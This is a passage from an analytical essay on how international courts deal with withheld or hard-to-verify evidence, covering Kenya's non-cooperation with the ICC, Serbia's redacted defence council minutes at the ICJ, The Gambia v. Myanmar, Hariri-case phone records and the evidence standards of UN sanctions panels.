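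The prosecution won its appeal against the refusal to refer Kenya. The ICC's *Judgment on the Prosecutor's appeal against Trial Chamber V(B)'s Decision* (2015) requires judges applying Article 87(7) to decide first whether the state's failure to comply has prevented the court from doing its work, and then whether a referral is appropriate, either to get help in obtaining the evidence or to deal with the failure in some other way. The appeals judges found that errors had kept the trial judges from reaching a conclusive answer to the first question, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Trial judges asked to re-examine Kenya's cooperation and referral to ASP*.

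The trial judges referred Kenya to the Assembly on 19 September 2016 (Hansen 2016, *Referring Kenya to the ICC Assembly of States Parties, Part 2*). The ICC president's letter of referral went to the Assembly the following February, almost five years after the first request for records (ICC 2017). The judges had formally closed the case in March 2015, so there was no longer a trial in which anyone could use the documents.

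The referral put Kenya's breach on record, and Human Rights Watch (2016) urged the court's members to make sure "the message is heard in Nairobi". But the statute specifies no penalty for the Assembly to impose, and the Coalition for the ICC had warned in 2015 that the Assembly had no mechanism for handling such a case. At best, a referral this late might make other governments a little more careful.

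A referral would be even harder to obtain against a state that cited national security. The judges could check Kenya's excuses against a form on a government website, but they could not check reasons a state kept secret. A state may not even need to invoke Article 72, since it can say that it has no records, as Kenya's intelligence service did. Such a claim may be true, but outsiders can do little to test it.

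### What judges can infer from a refusal

Judges can draw inferences without the Assembly, and doing so can significantly help a defendant. The court's statute forbids judges from shifting the burden of proof to the accused, so a defendant needs only an inference strong enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

Suppose a colonel is accused of ordering an attack but says the army had removed him from command the day before. The army's personnel order would show whether he is right, but the state refuses to release it. The judges can infer that the personnel order may well support him, which could be enough for an acquittal.

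Now suppose the prosecutor wants the file because he believes it contains the colonel's order to attack. The judges know only that the state does not want anyone to read it. The state might be hiding the colonel's guilt, but it might also be protecting an informer, an ally or a different officer, so its refusal cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt that the colonel gave the order. Holding the refusal against the colonel would also be unfair, because he does not control the file and may want the court to see it.

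That objection is weaker when the accused runs the government. The victims' lawyer in the Kenyatta case argued that Kenya's refusals were consistent with a campaign by Kenyatta to end the proceedings. Even if that was true, the missing bank statements could not have shown that he organised violence. An inference against him could only have supported a conclusion that other evidence had already nearly established.

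A government can therefore help a defendant it supports by withholding documents. The threat of an inference works better against a government that wants a conviction, because its refusal may lead to an acquittal. Croatia's conduct towards Blaškić doesn't quite fit either case if it was protecting other people by hiding documents that would have helped him. An inference in his favour could have reduced the damage, but only if the judges had known roughly what was missing.

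Zemach (2014) argues that in practice neither favourable inferences nor a stay of proceedings guarantees a fair trial, and proposes reforming the prosecution's work instead. The criticism of inferences is convincing, because defence lawyers must name the fact they want judges to infer, and they may not know what is in a closed archive. A stay depends less on such details, since the judges need only conclude that the trial cannot be fair without the file.

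## Serbia's redacted defence council records at the International Court of Justice

The ICJ should find it easier than a criminal court to justify an adverse inference, which means holding a missing document against a party. A criminal court that does this may punish an accused person who never controlled the document. In ICJ cases both sides are states, and the one that withholds a document is usually the one it might harm. The Court had an opportunity to draw such an inference in the genocide case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Yugoslavia in 1993, which ended in 2007 as a case against Serbia. The judges did not ask for the blacked-out passages in Serbia's wartime defence records, and never said whether they drew any conclusion from Serbia's failure to produce them.

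### What the minutes might have proved

Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, set up the Supreme Defence Council in 1992. Its members were the presidents of Yugoslavia and of the two republics, so Slobodan Milošević sat on it throughout the Bosnian war as president of Serbia. The Serbian website Peščanik describes it as in charge of the country's strategic goals and army. The army's chief of staff attended its meetings, and stenographers transcribed them.

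Bosnia's case was difficult because the soldiers who carried out the Srebrenica massacre belonged to the Bosnian Serb army, which had its own commanders and government. Belgrade paid many of the army's officers and supplied much of its equipment, but such support does not by itself make a state responsible for a foreign force. The ICJ holds the state responsible only if the force depends on it so completely that it is really part of the state, or if the force carried out the particular operation on the state's instructions or under its effective control.

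Payroll records could show support, but to show control, Bosnia needed evidence of what leaders in Belgrade had told Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, to do. Showing complicity required evidence of what those leaders had learned of his plans while they were still helping him. The minutes of meetings between Milošević and the head of the army were an obvious source of such evidence.

### How the passages stayed secret

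The ICTY's prosecutors wanted the minutes for their case against Milošević. According to a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, getting the minutes took two years of talks, court orders and diplomatic pressure. Belgrade then asked for the cuts to protect its defence at the ICJ. A lawyer involved said its representatives were open about this motive, even while they argued that national security was at stake.

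The tribunal's judges granted protection under Rule 54 bis anyway, so the prosecutors and judges in Milošević's trial could read passages that were blacked out for the public and Bosnia's lawyers. Because the protective orders did not prevent Serbia from releasing its own documents, Bosnia could ask the ICJ to request them from Serbia without asking the ICTY to change the orders.

The International Court of Justice's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007) records that Bosnia asked the Court on 28 December 2005, two months before the hearings, to call for a number of documents. After the Court asked for more information, Bosnia limited its request to the redacted sections of Serbia's defence council records. On 2 February 2006 the registrar told both sides that the judges had decided not to call for the documents "at this stage of the proceedings" but had reserved the right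 to do so later.

During the hearings, Bosnia's deputy agent, Phon van den Biesen, asked the Court not to let Serbia respond to Bosnia's quotations from the redacted minutes unless it handed over complete copies at the same time. Otherwise, he said, Serbia would have "an overriding advantage". The complaint was fair, because Serbia's lawyers could read the missing lines before answering and Bosnia's could not. The judges refused this request too.

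### What the Court said in 2007

Bosnia argued that Serbia's refusal to produce the full text should reverse the burden of proof, at least on whether Serbia was responsible for the Bosnian Serbs' acts. In paragraphs 204 to 206 of its judgment of 26 February 2007, the Court began with the ordinary rule that a party asserting a fact must prove it. It noted that the council had classified the documents as a military secret and the government of Serbia and Montenegro had classified them as a matter of national security, but it did not ask whether either classification was justified.

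The International Court of Justice's stated reason for not calling for the passages was that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the ICTY's public records, and had made full use of it. For example, the British general Richard Dannatt had drawn on those records when he testified for Bosnia about relations between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. The Court added that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions, but it did not say whether it had drawn any.

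The Court never called for the council's minutes, so Serbia never had to refuse, and the Court had no refusal to note formally under Article 49 of its statute. It therefore avoided having to decide what a refusal would mean.

The two sides also disagreed about how much proof Bosnia needed. Bosnia proposed the balance of probabilities, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty rather than a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible for it. For alleged breaches of the duties to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

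The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. They held by 13 votes to two that Serbia had not committed it, and by 11 to four that Serbia had not been complicit. They concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Belgrade's instructions or effective control. But Serbia had failed to use its influence to prevent the genocide, and had failed to punish it because it had not arrested Mladić or cooperated fully with the ICTY. As evidence against Serbia on prevention, the Court quoted Wesley Clark's testimony from another court, which the United States had allowed with conditions, that Milošević said he had warned Mladić.

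### The objections

The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh of Jordan, was one of the two judges who would have held Serbia responsible for the genocide itself. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), he argued that the council's documents could reasonably be expected to shed light on the two central questions, intent and Serbia's responsibility for the Bosnian Serbs. He thought the judges should have asked for the documents and that, having decided not to, they should at least have shifted the burden of proof to Serbia or been more willing to draw inferences in Bosnia's favour.

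The majority's explanation does not answer him. Bosnia had a great deal of evidence, but the Court found that it fell short on exactly the point the missing passages might have covered, and many documents about a war cannot replace one that records a decision. Sakib Softić, who led Bosnia's legal team, said in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the Court had said it already had enough evidence to decide the case. It may have had enough to reach a decision, but it could not know whether the full minutes would have changed that decision.

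The judges' guidance on evidence also supported asking for the unredacted records. They said they preferred contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge, and would pay particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representatives acknowledged facts unfavourable to that state. A stenographer's record of Serbia's president talking to his generals fits that description very closely.

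Antonio Cassese, the ICTY's first president, made a broader attack in the Guardian the day after the judgment, writing that the Court had demanded an unrealistically high standard of proof. Cassese had helped develop the ICTY's looser "overall control" test, under which a state's general role in organising and planning a force's operations can be enough. The ICJ had declined to use that test to decide responsibility for genocide. If it had used the test, the redacted passages might have mattered less, because the evidence of Belgrade's support for the Bosnian Serb army was already substantial.

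### What Corfu Channel allowed

Al-Khasawneh's appeal to inference goes back to the Court's first contentious case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania, and the judges asked Britain for its naval orders, known as XCU, which might have shown whether the ships were just passing through or were there to put pressure on Albania. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

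In its April 1949 judgment, the Court said it could not draw any conclusion from this refusal that differed from what the actual events showed. It looked at how the ships had made the passage and held that the passage was lawful. Britain therefore suffered no disadvantage on that point from keeping its orders secret.

Albania fared worse, although nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The Court reasoned that a state with exclusive control of its territory can keep direct proof from its opponent. The injured state should therefore have "more liberal recourse" to inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on that stretch of coast, and experts who went there reported that lookouts should have seen anyone laying mines. The Court inferred that Albania had known about the minefield and held that it should have warned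 the ships.

The Court did not treat either state's silence as proof. It based its inference against Albania on the lookout posts and the experts' visit. Albania's control of its waters did not reverse the burden of proof either, so even this precedent did not support everything Bosnia wanted in 2007.

Corfu Channel did support some of what Bosnia wanted. The 1949 judgment allowed more generous inferences against a state with exclusive control of territory because the other side could not reach the evidence there. Serbia did not govern Srebrenica, but it had exclusive control of the unredacted minutes, and the same reasoning applies equally to documents a state withholds. Judges could reasonably extend the rule from territory to documents, as Al-Khasawneh in effect proposed, while still requiring other evidence to support any inference. In 2007 the International Court of Justice cited Corfu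 Channel for its demanding standard of proof, but did not apply its more generous approach to inference to the council's records.

The Court came closer to doing so in 2010, in a less serious case about Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. The judges said that Guinea could not always be expected to prove that Congolese officials had failed to follow a required procedure, because a government that had followed it could usually produce documents to show this. This rule helps when a state should have a record of acting lawfully, but it would have helped Bosnia much less, because Serbia was not required to keep proof that it had not ordered a massacre.

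### Why an inference might not have been enough

The Court's 2007 decision is easier to defend than its explanation for it. Suppose the minutes of a 1994 meeting contain an item on aid to the Bosnian Serbs, followed by half a page of black bars. A judge could reasonably infer that the hidden lines describe money, fuel or ammunition, and perhaps that they embarrass Serbia, but not that Milošević ordered killings at Srebrenica a year later. If the evidence must be "fully conclusive", a guess about the redacted text cannot prove that connection.

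The Court found that the Bosnian Serbs formed the intent to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica only around 12 or 13 July 1995, after capturing the town. Minutes of earlier meetings might show how far Belgrade supported or directed Mladić in general, but not that it knew of a plan he had not yet made.

Serbia had also fought for years to keep the passages secret, and would probably have refused a request that the judges could not enforce. The judges may have been reluctant to undermine protection that another UN court had granted.

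These are good reasons to expect little from a request, but they do not explain why the Court never made one. Serbia might have offered a summary or allowed a few judges to read the passages, as the ICTY had proposed in the Blaškić case. If Serbia had refused outright, the Court would have had to explain how it interpreted the refusal. Lack of time is a poor excuse, because the Court did not give judgment until nine months after the hearings ended.

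### Hartmann's conviction and the later records

The public learned more about the ICTY's protective decisions from Florence Hartmann, a French journalist and former spokeswoman for its chief prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte. In a 2007 book and a January 2008 article, she described two confidential appeal decisions about the council's records and criticised the judges for keeping evidence from the ICJ. She did not publish the redacted passages. The ICTY convicted her of contempt in September 2009 and fined her €7,000, and its appeals judges upheld the conviction in 2011.

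The tribunal worried that states would stop cooperating if people could disclose its confidential decisions without consequences. That concern is serious, but Hartmann had mostly revealed the judges' reasoning, which is much less sensitive than what Serbia's generals had said. Keeping the reasoning secret also prevented outsiders from checking whether the tribunal had protected national security or helped Serbia with its lawsuit. The judges could have published the decisions with the sensitive facts removed, as they had in the 2002 appeal on Rule 70. Instead, they converted Hartmann's unpaid fine to seven days in prison, and in March 2016 UN guards arrested her outside the courthouse, where she had come for the verdict on Radovan Karadžić, the former Bosnian Serb leader.

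By November 2007, extracts from the minutes had already appeared in a book published in Montenegro. In an article that month, listed in an index kept by Balkan Witness, Edina Bećirević thought the extracts hinted that the ICJ may have been wrong. Another article in the index says the documents confirm that Belgrade directly controlled the Bosnian Serbs' political and military structures.

Much more of the council's records became public through the ICTY trial of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff from 1993 to 1998. They show that the council dealt with supplies for the Bosnian Serb army and approved a personnel centre through which Yugoslav officers served in that army while Belgrade kept paying them. This was strong evidence that the Bosnian Serb army depended on Belgrade. But the ICJ already knew about the personnel centre in 2007 and did not consider it sufficient, and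 no order for the Srebrenica killings has emerged from the minutes.

The ICTY's judges had the council's records in evidence and did not find that Perišić had effective control over the Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica. A majority convicted him in 2011 of aiding crimes there and in Sarajevo, and the appeals judges acquitted him in 2013. His case concerned his criminal guilt, not Serbia's responsibility as a state, so it does not settle what the ICJ would have decided. But it suggests that the full minutes would probably not have changed the ICJ's finding that Serbia did not commit the genocide itself. The finding on complicity is less secure, because four judges disagreed with it and it depended on what officials in Belgrade knew over a few days in July.

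No court has tested this. The ICJ can revise a judgment if a decisive new fact is discovered, but only within ten years of the judgment. Softić filed a request days before the deadline in February 2017, and the Court took no action on it because Bosnia's divided presidency had not authorised him.

### Myanmar's non-cooperation

The Court faced an uncooperative state again in the case The Gambia brought in 2019 over the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers accused the military of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing (The Standard, *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence*, 2026). Myanmar replied that The Gambia had not met its burden of proof (DVB, *Myanmar tells International Court of Justice Gambia has not proven Rohingya genocide*, 2026).

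Many lawyers doubted that The Gambia could succeed. Before the judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that the Court's rules on evidence were designed to make findings of genocide rare. The judges require fully conclusive evidence, and genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from a pattern of conduct.

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ nevertheless found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. Becker and Trapp (2026), in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, describe this as the first time the court has held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. The judges did not lower the standard of proof. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), notes that they reaffirmed the need for fully conclusive evidence and gave considerable weight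 to the work of UN investigators.

The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) discusses Myanmar's "non-co-operation" under its own heading (paragraphs 128 to 131) within the section on evidential weight. The 2007 judgment dealt with Serbia's documents under the burden of proof. The new placement suggests that the judges saw a state's failure to cooperate as a factor in weighing the evidence, not as a reason to make Myanmar disprove the charge.

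Myanmar's files also mattered less than Serbia's had. Myanmar's own army carried out the attacks, so The Gambia did not need minutes or payrolls to connect the killers to the state. More than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, where investigators could interview them without Myanmar's permission. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found many features of the operations inconsistent with a counter-insurgency campaign.

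The six dissenting judges thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the same conduct. Army orders or records of meetings might have helped settle that disagreement, but the majority could infer intent from what the soldiers did. Bosnia could not prove Serbia's control in the same way, because the actions of the Bosnian Serb soldiers at Srebrenica could not show whether anyone in Belgrade had directed them.

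## Telephone records supplied through Lebanon to the Special Tribunal

On 14 February 2005, a bomber killed Rafik Hariri in Beirut by blowing up his convoy. A video then attributed the attack to an Islamist group that did not exist. Those responsible left much less evidence for a court than Myanmar's soldiers had. The prosecutor of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon had little direct evidence of who was behind the attack, and built the case mainly on mobile phone records.

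The difficulty with these records was that Lebanese phone companies had collected them years earlier, and nobody from the tribunal had watched them do it. The United States had asked the ICTY to withhold information from the defence, and the UN had asked the same of the ICC, but nobody asked the Special Tribunal to withhold these records.

### What the records contain

A call data record lists the calling and receiving numbers and the date, time and duration of the call, but not what was said. It also identifies the handset and the cells in which the call began and ended. A cell is the area served by a particular antenna.

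The Security Council set up a UN commission in April 2005 to help Lebanon investigate the bombing. The commission, and later the tribunal's prosecutor, obtained the records of every mobile call and text message in Lebanon from 2003 to 2010. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2015) explained that some records came directly from the operators, which had kept them for billing, and others through requests to the Lebanese authorities. Traldi (2020), in *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Hands Down Historic Verdict on Hariri Assassination Charges*, traces the case back to phone analysis by a Lebanese officer, Wissam Eid.

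The prosecution's analysts turned the raw data into call sequence tables, which show a particular phone's calls in readable form. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, there were too many raw records for the judges to admit them as evidence.

### From a group of phones to a named man

The prosecution's reasoning had four steps:

1. Analysts looked for closed networks, groups of phones that called each other and almost nobody else. They identified four, which they labelled red, green, blue and yellow, and a separate group of three "purple" phones. Most people call relatives and shops, so a phone that calls only a few others probably has a special purpose.
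2. They compared the cells these phones used with Hariri's movements. Phones that kept appearing near him for weeks probably belonged to people who were watching him.
3. They looked for an ordinary personal phone that used the same cells as a network phone at about the same times. This is called co-location, and it suggests that one person was carrying both.
4. They worked out who used the personal phone, from subscriber details, witnesses, documents and the people it called.

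Suppose an anonymous phone makes calls from a Beirut suburb at nine in the morning, a coastal town at noon and a mountain village at five. A personal phone uses the same three cells within minutes of each call. Thousands of phones were in the suburb that morning. If one in 100 of them was in the town at noon, and one in 100 of those reached the village by five, then only one in 10,000 would match by chance. Ten more matches in the suburb would add much less evidence that one person carried both phones, because many people spend all day there.

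Two colleagues sharing a car would produce the same pattern. Analysts can partly rule this out by checking whether the two phones ever call each other or are in use at the same time.

The trial judges accepted this kind of evidence against Salim Ayyash, a Hezbollah supporter. The Algemeiner's *UN Tribunal Convicts Main Defendant in Hariri Assassination Case* (2020) reports that they were satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that he had one of the six phones used by the assassination team. But the method fails against anyone careful enough to leave their own phone at home, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Lebanon's Frustrating Day of Judgment* notes that the prosecutor never identified the other five users.

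For the last step, the prosecution used much more than phone data. To link phones to another accused, Hassan Merhi, it submitted press reports of his younger brother's funeral in March 2004, because two phones had used masts near the family's house at around that time. It also submitted a minister's agenda book and a former general's phonebook to help identify the accused's contacts. The judges admitted all of these in the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision Admitting 12 Documents and a Witness' Statements Related to Hezbollah* (2017).

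ICC judges have since held that call records alone cannot attribute a phone to a person or prove that two identified people spoke, according to Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025).

### The missing judge's order

Lawyers for Hussein Oneissi, another of the accused, asked the tribunal to exclude the call tables because no judge had authorised the transfer of the underlying records. On 28 July 2015 the appeals judges rejected this argument.

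The tribunal's judges first held that the commission and the prosecutor did not need a judge's permission to obtain the telephone records. The Security Council had given both of them wide powers to collect evidence, and had told the commission only to take Lebanese law "into account". Lebanon had asked for outside investigators so that they could work without interference.

The harder question was whether the transfer violated the right to privacy, since the tribunal's Rule 162 excludes evidence obtained in breach of human rights standards. The majority saw a compelling case that the right covers call records, which can reveal a person's habits and friends without showing what was said. But they found the interference proportionate because companies had collected the data for billing, investigators wanted it for a crime that had already happened, and only the judges, lawyers and their staff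 could use it.

Judge Ralph Riachy agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning contradicted itself. In his view, if the records were private, a 1959 Lebanese decree required authorisation from the country's prosecutor-general, and the transfer was illegal without it. He upheld the transfer only because he thought the right to privacy did not cover these records. Judge David Baragwanath dissented.

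The majority's reasoning is also weak because it never asked whether investigators needed eight calendar years of the whole population's calls to solve a bombing in early 2005, even though its own test required the least intrusive measure that would work. It was more convincing in treating legality and accuracy as separate questions, because a judge's approval would have protected people's privacy without making the records more reliable. The trial judges still had to examine how the companies had collected, stored and retrieved the data.

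### One conviction, then three

On 18 August 2020 the trial judges convicted Ayyash on every charge and acquitted Merhi, Oneissi and Assad Sabra. The prosecution appealed against the acquittals of Merhi and Oneissi, whom it accused of preparing and spreading the false claim of responsibility. In March 2022 the appeals judges convicted both men.

The prosecution's broadest complaint was that the trial judges had applied the wrong legal standards to circumstantial evidence. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (2022) rejected it. The trial and appeals chambers therefore largely agreed on how to assess phone evidence, but disagreed on what it proved in this case.

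One dispute was over whether Merhi had used Green 071, one of three phones in the green network. The phone's calls most often went through two cells in Beirut. A prosecution analyst noted that 14 of its 20 calls through the first cell were between 10:00 and 20:00, while eight of its ten calls through the second were outside those hours. Another phone linked to Merhi showed a similar pattern, which would be consistent with one man living near the second cell and working near the first.

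The trial judges chose a different definition of night, from 18:00 to 6:00, and counted 11 night-time calls through the "work" cell, which did not fit the pattern. The correct number was six. Merhi's lawyers admitted the mistake but called it minor. The appeals judges disagreed, and concluded from the evidence as a whole that any reasonable court would have had to attribute the phone to Merhi.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few calls. Correcting the count removed one reason for doubt but did not make the sample larger. The trial judges had also worried that the phones matched mostly within a small area of southern Beirut, and the prosecution could point to only two matches outside it. The case against Merhi became more convincing when the appeals judges added his contacts with other members of the green network.

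The chambers also disagreed about how precisely a cell can locate a phone. A witness from the operator Alfa had said its coverage maps were 60 to 70% accurate. According to the prosecution, the trial judges took this to mean that a cell might reach up to 40% farther than the map showed. Because area grows with the square of distance, that would nearly double the area (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). But the witness had also said trimming the outer edges of a map would make it more accurate, which suggests that most of the errors were at the edges. The appeals judges agreed that the trial judges had made the areas too large.

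The network was also congested after the explosion, and a busy cell can pass a call to its neighbour. The trial judges thought this made the location evidence for that afternoon unreliable, but the appeals judges disagreed. Even so, cell site analysis gives only an approximate location, according to British police guidance from the Forensic Capability Network (2025), which describes combining call data with radio surveys on the ground.

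For the convictions, the appeals judges relied on how the three purple phones were used as a group. They considered the phones' movements before the bombing and that afternoon, and noted that the users discarded all three afterwards. They held that this proved Merhi had coordinated Oneissi and the third user in preparing and spreading the false claim.

The phone evidence became more useful when the appeals judges changed the law on what prosecutors had to prove. The trial judges had required proof that accomplices knew Hariri was the target. The appeals judges held that accomplices only needed to know about the planned use of explosives, and they removed a similar requirement for conspiracy. Call records can show that people were working together, but they are weak evidence of what those people had been told.

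All the accused were absent throughout, so their lawyers had no client in court to explain where he had been or who else had used a phone. In March 2021 the appeals judges ruled, by a majority, that lawyers for an absent man could not appeal against his conviction, so no higher court reviewed the case against Ayyash. The convicted men would have had a right to a retrial if they had appeared, but UN News' *Justice served* (2023) reported that all three were still at large when the tribunal closed.

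### The tribunal's rules on secrets

The tribunal had rules for confidential evidence, but the dispute over the call records did not depend on them. The judges adopted the tribunal's first rules in March 2009. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence Explanatory Memorandum* (2009), the judges had to be guided by Lebanon's criminal procedure code and by other materials, including the rules of the ICTY and the ICC.

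Rule 117 covered disclosure that might harm the security interests of a state or international body. Under Rule 118, the prosecutor could not disclose security-sensitive information received in confidence unless the provider consented, much as under the ICTY's Rule 70. Rule 119 provided for a special counsel, an independent lawyer who could help protect the accused's interests when the accused could not see the material. This addressed a weakness in the ICTY's Blaškić procedure, in which nobody spoke for the defence.

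The call records did not need this protection, because defence lawyers had access to them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Rule 118 was used for other material, because the rule protects the source of information as well as its content.

### Had someone tampered with the data?

In 2010 Lebanese authorities arrested employees of the mobile operator Alfa on suspicion of spying for Israel. Hezbollah argued that Israel had penetrated the country's phone networks and could have manipulated the evidence. The arrests made the claim worth investigating, but a spy who can read an operator's records cannot necessarily change them. A forger would also have had to invent months of calls that matched real people's movements and the records of everyone they called.

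A Lebanese intelligence officer's account weakens the claim for the green phones. Wissam al-Hassan, who had been Hariri's chief of security, told investigators that he spoke with Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2005. By his account, Nasrallah said that Hezbollah owned a group of phones known as Network 2 and used it to track suspected Israeli agents, and gave him some of the agents' numbers. Lebanese security officers then found that two of the green phones had repeatedly been in the same places as some or all of three of those numbers. In August 2010 Nasrallah publicly confirmed giving al-Hassan information about the tracking of an Israeli agent.

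If al-Hassan's account is right, Israel did not invent the green network. But he died before the defence could question him, and the trial judges dismissed his account as unreliable hearsay. The appeals judges accepted it because it was supported by Nasrallah's statement and by the security officers' report, which the trial judgment had not mentioned. That report also gives some support to Hezbollah's innocent explanation for the phones, so other evidence was needed to connect them to the bombing.

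### Checking records after the fact

A court can still test data it did not collect. The Leiden Guidelines recommend evidence about how an operator created, stored and retrieved its records, and about who has held them since. An operator's watermark can also help. Whoever prepared the tables should explain how, because processing can introduce errors. In *Prosecutor v Ayyash et al* (2018), the Special Tribunal for Lebanon considered a statement about removing duplicate rows. Read with an internal memorandum, the statement referred to filtering and did not mean that anyone had directly altered the original exhibit.

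These checks rely heavily on the honesty of the operator and the analysts. A defence team with the complete data can check more independently by rebuilding the tables, looking for gaps, and searching for another personal phone that matches a network phone as well as the accused's does. That search would be impossible if the prosecutor handed over only the accused's calls. The enormous transfer that worried the privacy lawyers therefore also helped the defence test the case.

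The data can also be compared with events recorded elsewhere. If a phone appears near a family's house on the day of a funeral that newspapers reported, a forger would have had to know about the funeral and think to include it. A call between customers of different companies may leave a record at each, and a forger would have to alter both.

None of this would reliably expose an insider who changed the records and made every related entry agree before the investigators copied them. The best protection is a copy made before anyone had a reason to change the data, such as an old backup or a bill that a customer received in January 2005.

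## How UN panels of experts source and corroborate their findings

A UN panel of experts has to ask for its evidence and may get no answer, whereas the prosecutor at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon could obtain every mobile call record in the country. The Secretary-General chooses a panel's members after consulting the Security Council committee they report to. The UN Secretary-General's *Letter dated 5 June 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), for example, names the fifth and sixth members of the Libya panel.

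Panels depend on governments even for travel. In 2024 the Sudan panel asked to visit Chad's border with Darfur, the region of western Sudan covered by the UN sanctions. Chad never responded, despite letters and meetings in New York. The war also kept the panel out of Darfur, so it interviewed people by telephone and in cities such as Kampala, Nairobi and Addis Ababa.

The committee also reads each report before the public does. *Letter dated 6 December 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2024) records a gap of about a month between delivery and publication. The Sudan panel delivered its report on 23 December 2024, and the UN issued it in mid-April 2025.

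### Early panels and their critics

The first panels wrote their own rules on evidence. In 1999 the UN Security Council set up a panel to find out who was helping UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, evade sanctions. In its March 2000 report, the panel accused several governments and the serving presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo. *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work* (Ricart, 2008) describes the rules the panel followed. It required more than one trusted source for every claim. For claims about political leaders, it required direct evidence confirmed by at least two other credible sources.

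These rules were fairly strict on paper, but they did not prevent criticism. The panel had relied heavily on videotaped interviews with UNITA defectors, and Human Rights Watch complained that nobody had fully transcribed the more than fifteen hours of footage. Several defectors from one movement may also repeat the same rumour, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Alex Vines, who had served on the Liberia panel, said the Angola panel left Zambia out of its report because it feared giving Angola a pretext to invade. The omission may have been responsible, but it made the report look biased against French-speaking countries, and opponents used this to attack the rest of the findings.

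A five-member body then took over the investigation. It promised strict standards of evidence and said it would put allegations to the people concerned so they could reply.

### The 2006 standards

In December 2006 a working group of the Security Council proposed common standards for all panels, in a document numbered S/2006/997. Paragraphs 17 to 32 cover how panels should gather evidence and present it. A panel that receives a confidential tip about an arms shipment should do roughly the following:

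1. Look for verified documents and, where possible, send its own experts to see and photograph the evidence.
2. Check the confidential information against independent sources.
3. Identify its sources where possible. If a government wants to stay anonymous, the panel can label its information "official but confidential".
4. Give the accused a chance to respond by a deadline.
5. Print a rebuttal in a later report if one arrives after publication.

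This gives panels more freedom than Rule 70 gave the ICTY's prosecutor, who could use a document only as a lead while it stayed secret. A panel can rely on a secret document in a published finding if it has checked the document's content against other sources. Readers can tell from the label that a government is behind the claim, but not which government or what it stands to gain.

The standards are also weak as rules. The format guidelines are non-binding, and phrases such as "whenever possible" and "if appropriate" soften many of the duties. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), adopted unanimously, the UN Security Council only "takes note with interest" of the working group's methods and asks its subsidiary bodies to take note too.

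Some of this flexibility is justified. A panel cannot inspect a warehouse in a city under siege, and asking an arms dealer to comment on a leaked invoice may reveal to him who leaked it. But the panel decides when a step is possible or appropriate, so a company that never got a chance to reply would struggle to show that anyone had broken a rule.

### How the Sudan panel applied them

In the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025), the experts say they worked "in full conformity" with the 2006 methods, but in the annex on methodology they say only that they "strived to adhere" to them.

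Under the rules in the annex, the panel accepted a photograph only if independent specialists in geolocation or metadata corroborated it or, failing that, at least three independent people who were there at the time did. It also required at least three independent sources for every air strike, including satellite images of damage that matched the particular attack. For most other claims, it promised "multiple, independent sources" without specifying how many. If naming a source would put someone in danger, at least two panel members had to share the information and keep it on file.

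The panel said it aimed for the "highest achievable standard of proof". That phrase describes how hard the experts tried, but not how sure they had to be before publishing. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2025), a human rights inquiry into the same war, uses a low but specific threshold, "reasonable grounds to believe".

Readers of the panel's report have to infer from its verbs how well it corroborated each finding. For example, the panel "verified" ten parachute drops of supplies to the Sudanese army and its allies in El Fasher, using footage and witness accounts. It was more careful about an ambush in North Darfur on 19 November 2024, in which fighters allied with the army captured ammunition from the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group they were fighting. Someone had destroyed or defaced most of the crates to hide their markings. The panel wrote that it "was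 informed" that the ammunition included 19 crates of mortar rounds and an unknown number of rocket-propelled grenades.

The panel interviewed 14 people about the ambush, including the local RSF command, and watched video the attackers supplied. Both sides discussed the ambush, so this is good evidence that it happened. It is much weaker evidence of what was in the crates, because the attackers had an interest in showing that the RSF was importing weapons. The panel asked possible manufacturers and two governments to help trace the ammunition, but it had to deliver its report less than five weeks after the ambush, and it named no country of origin.

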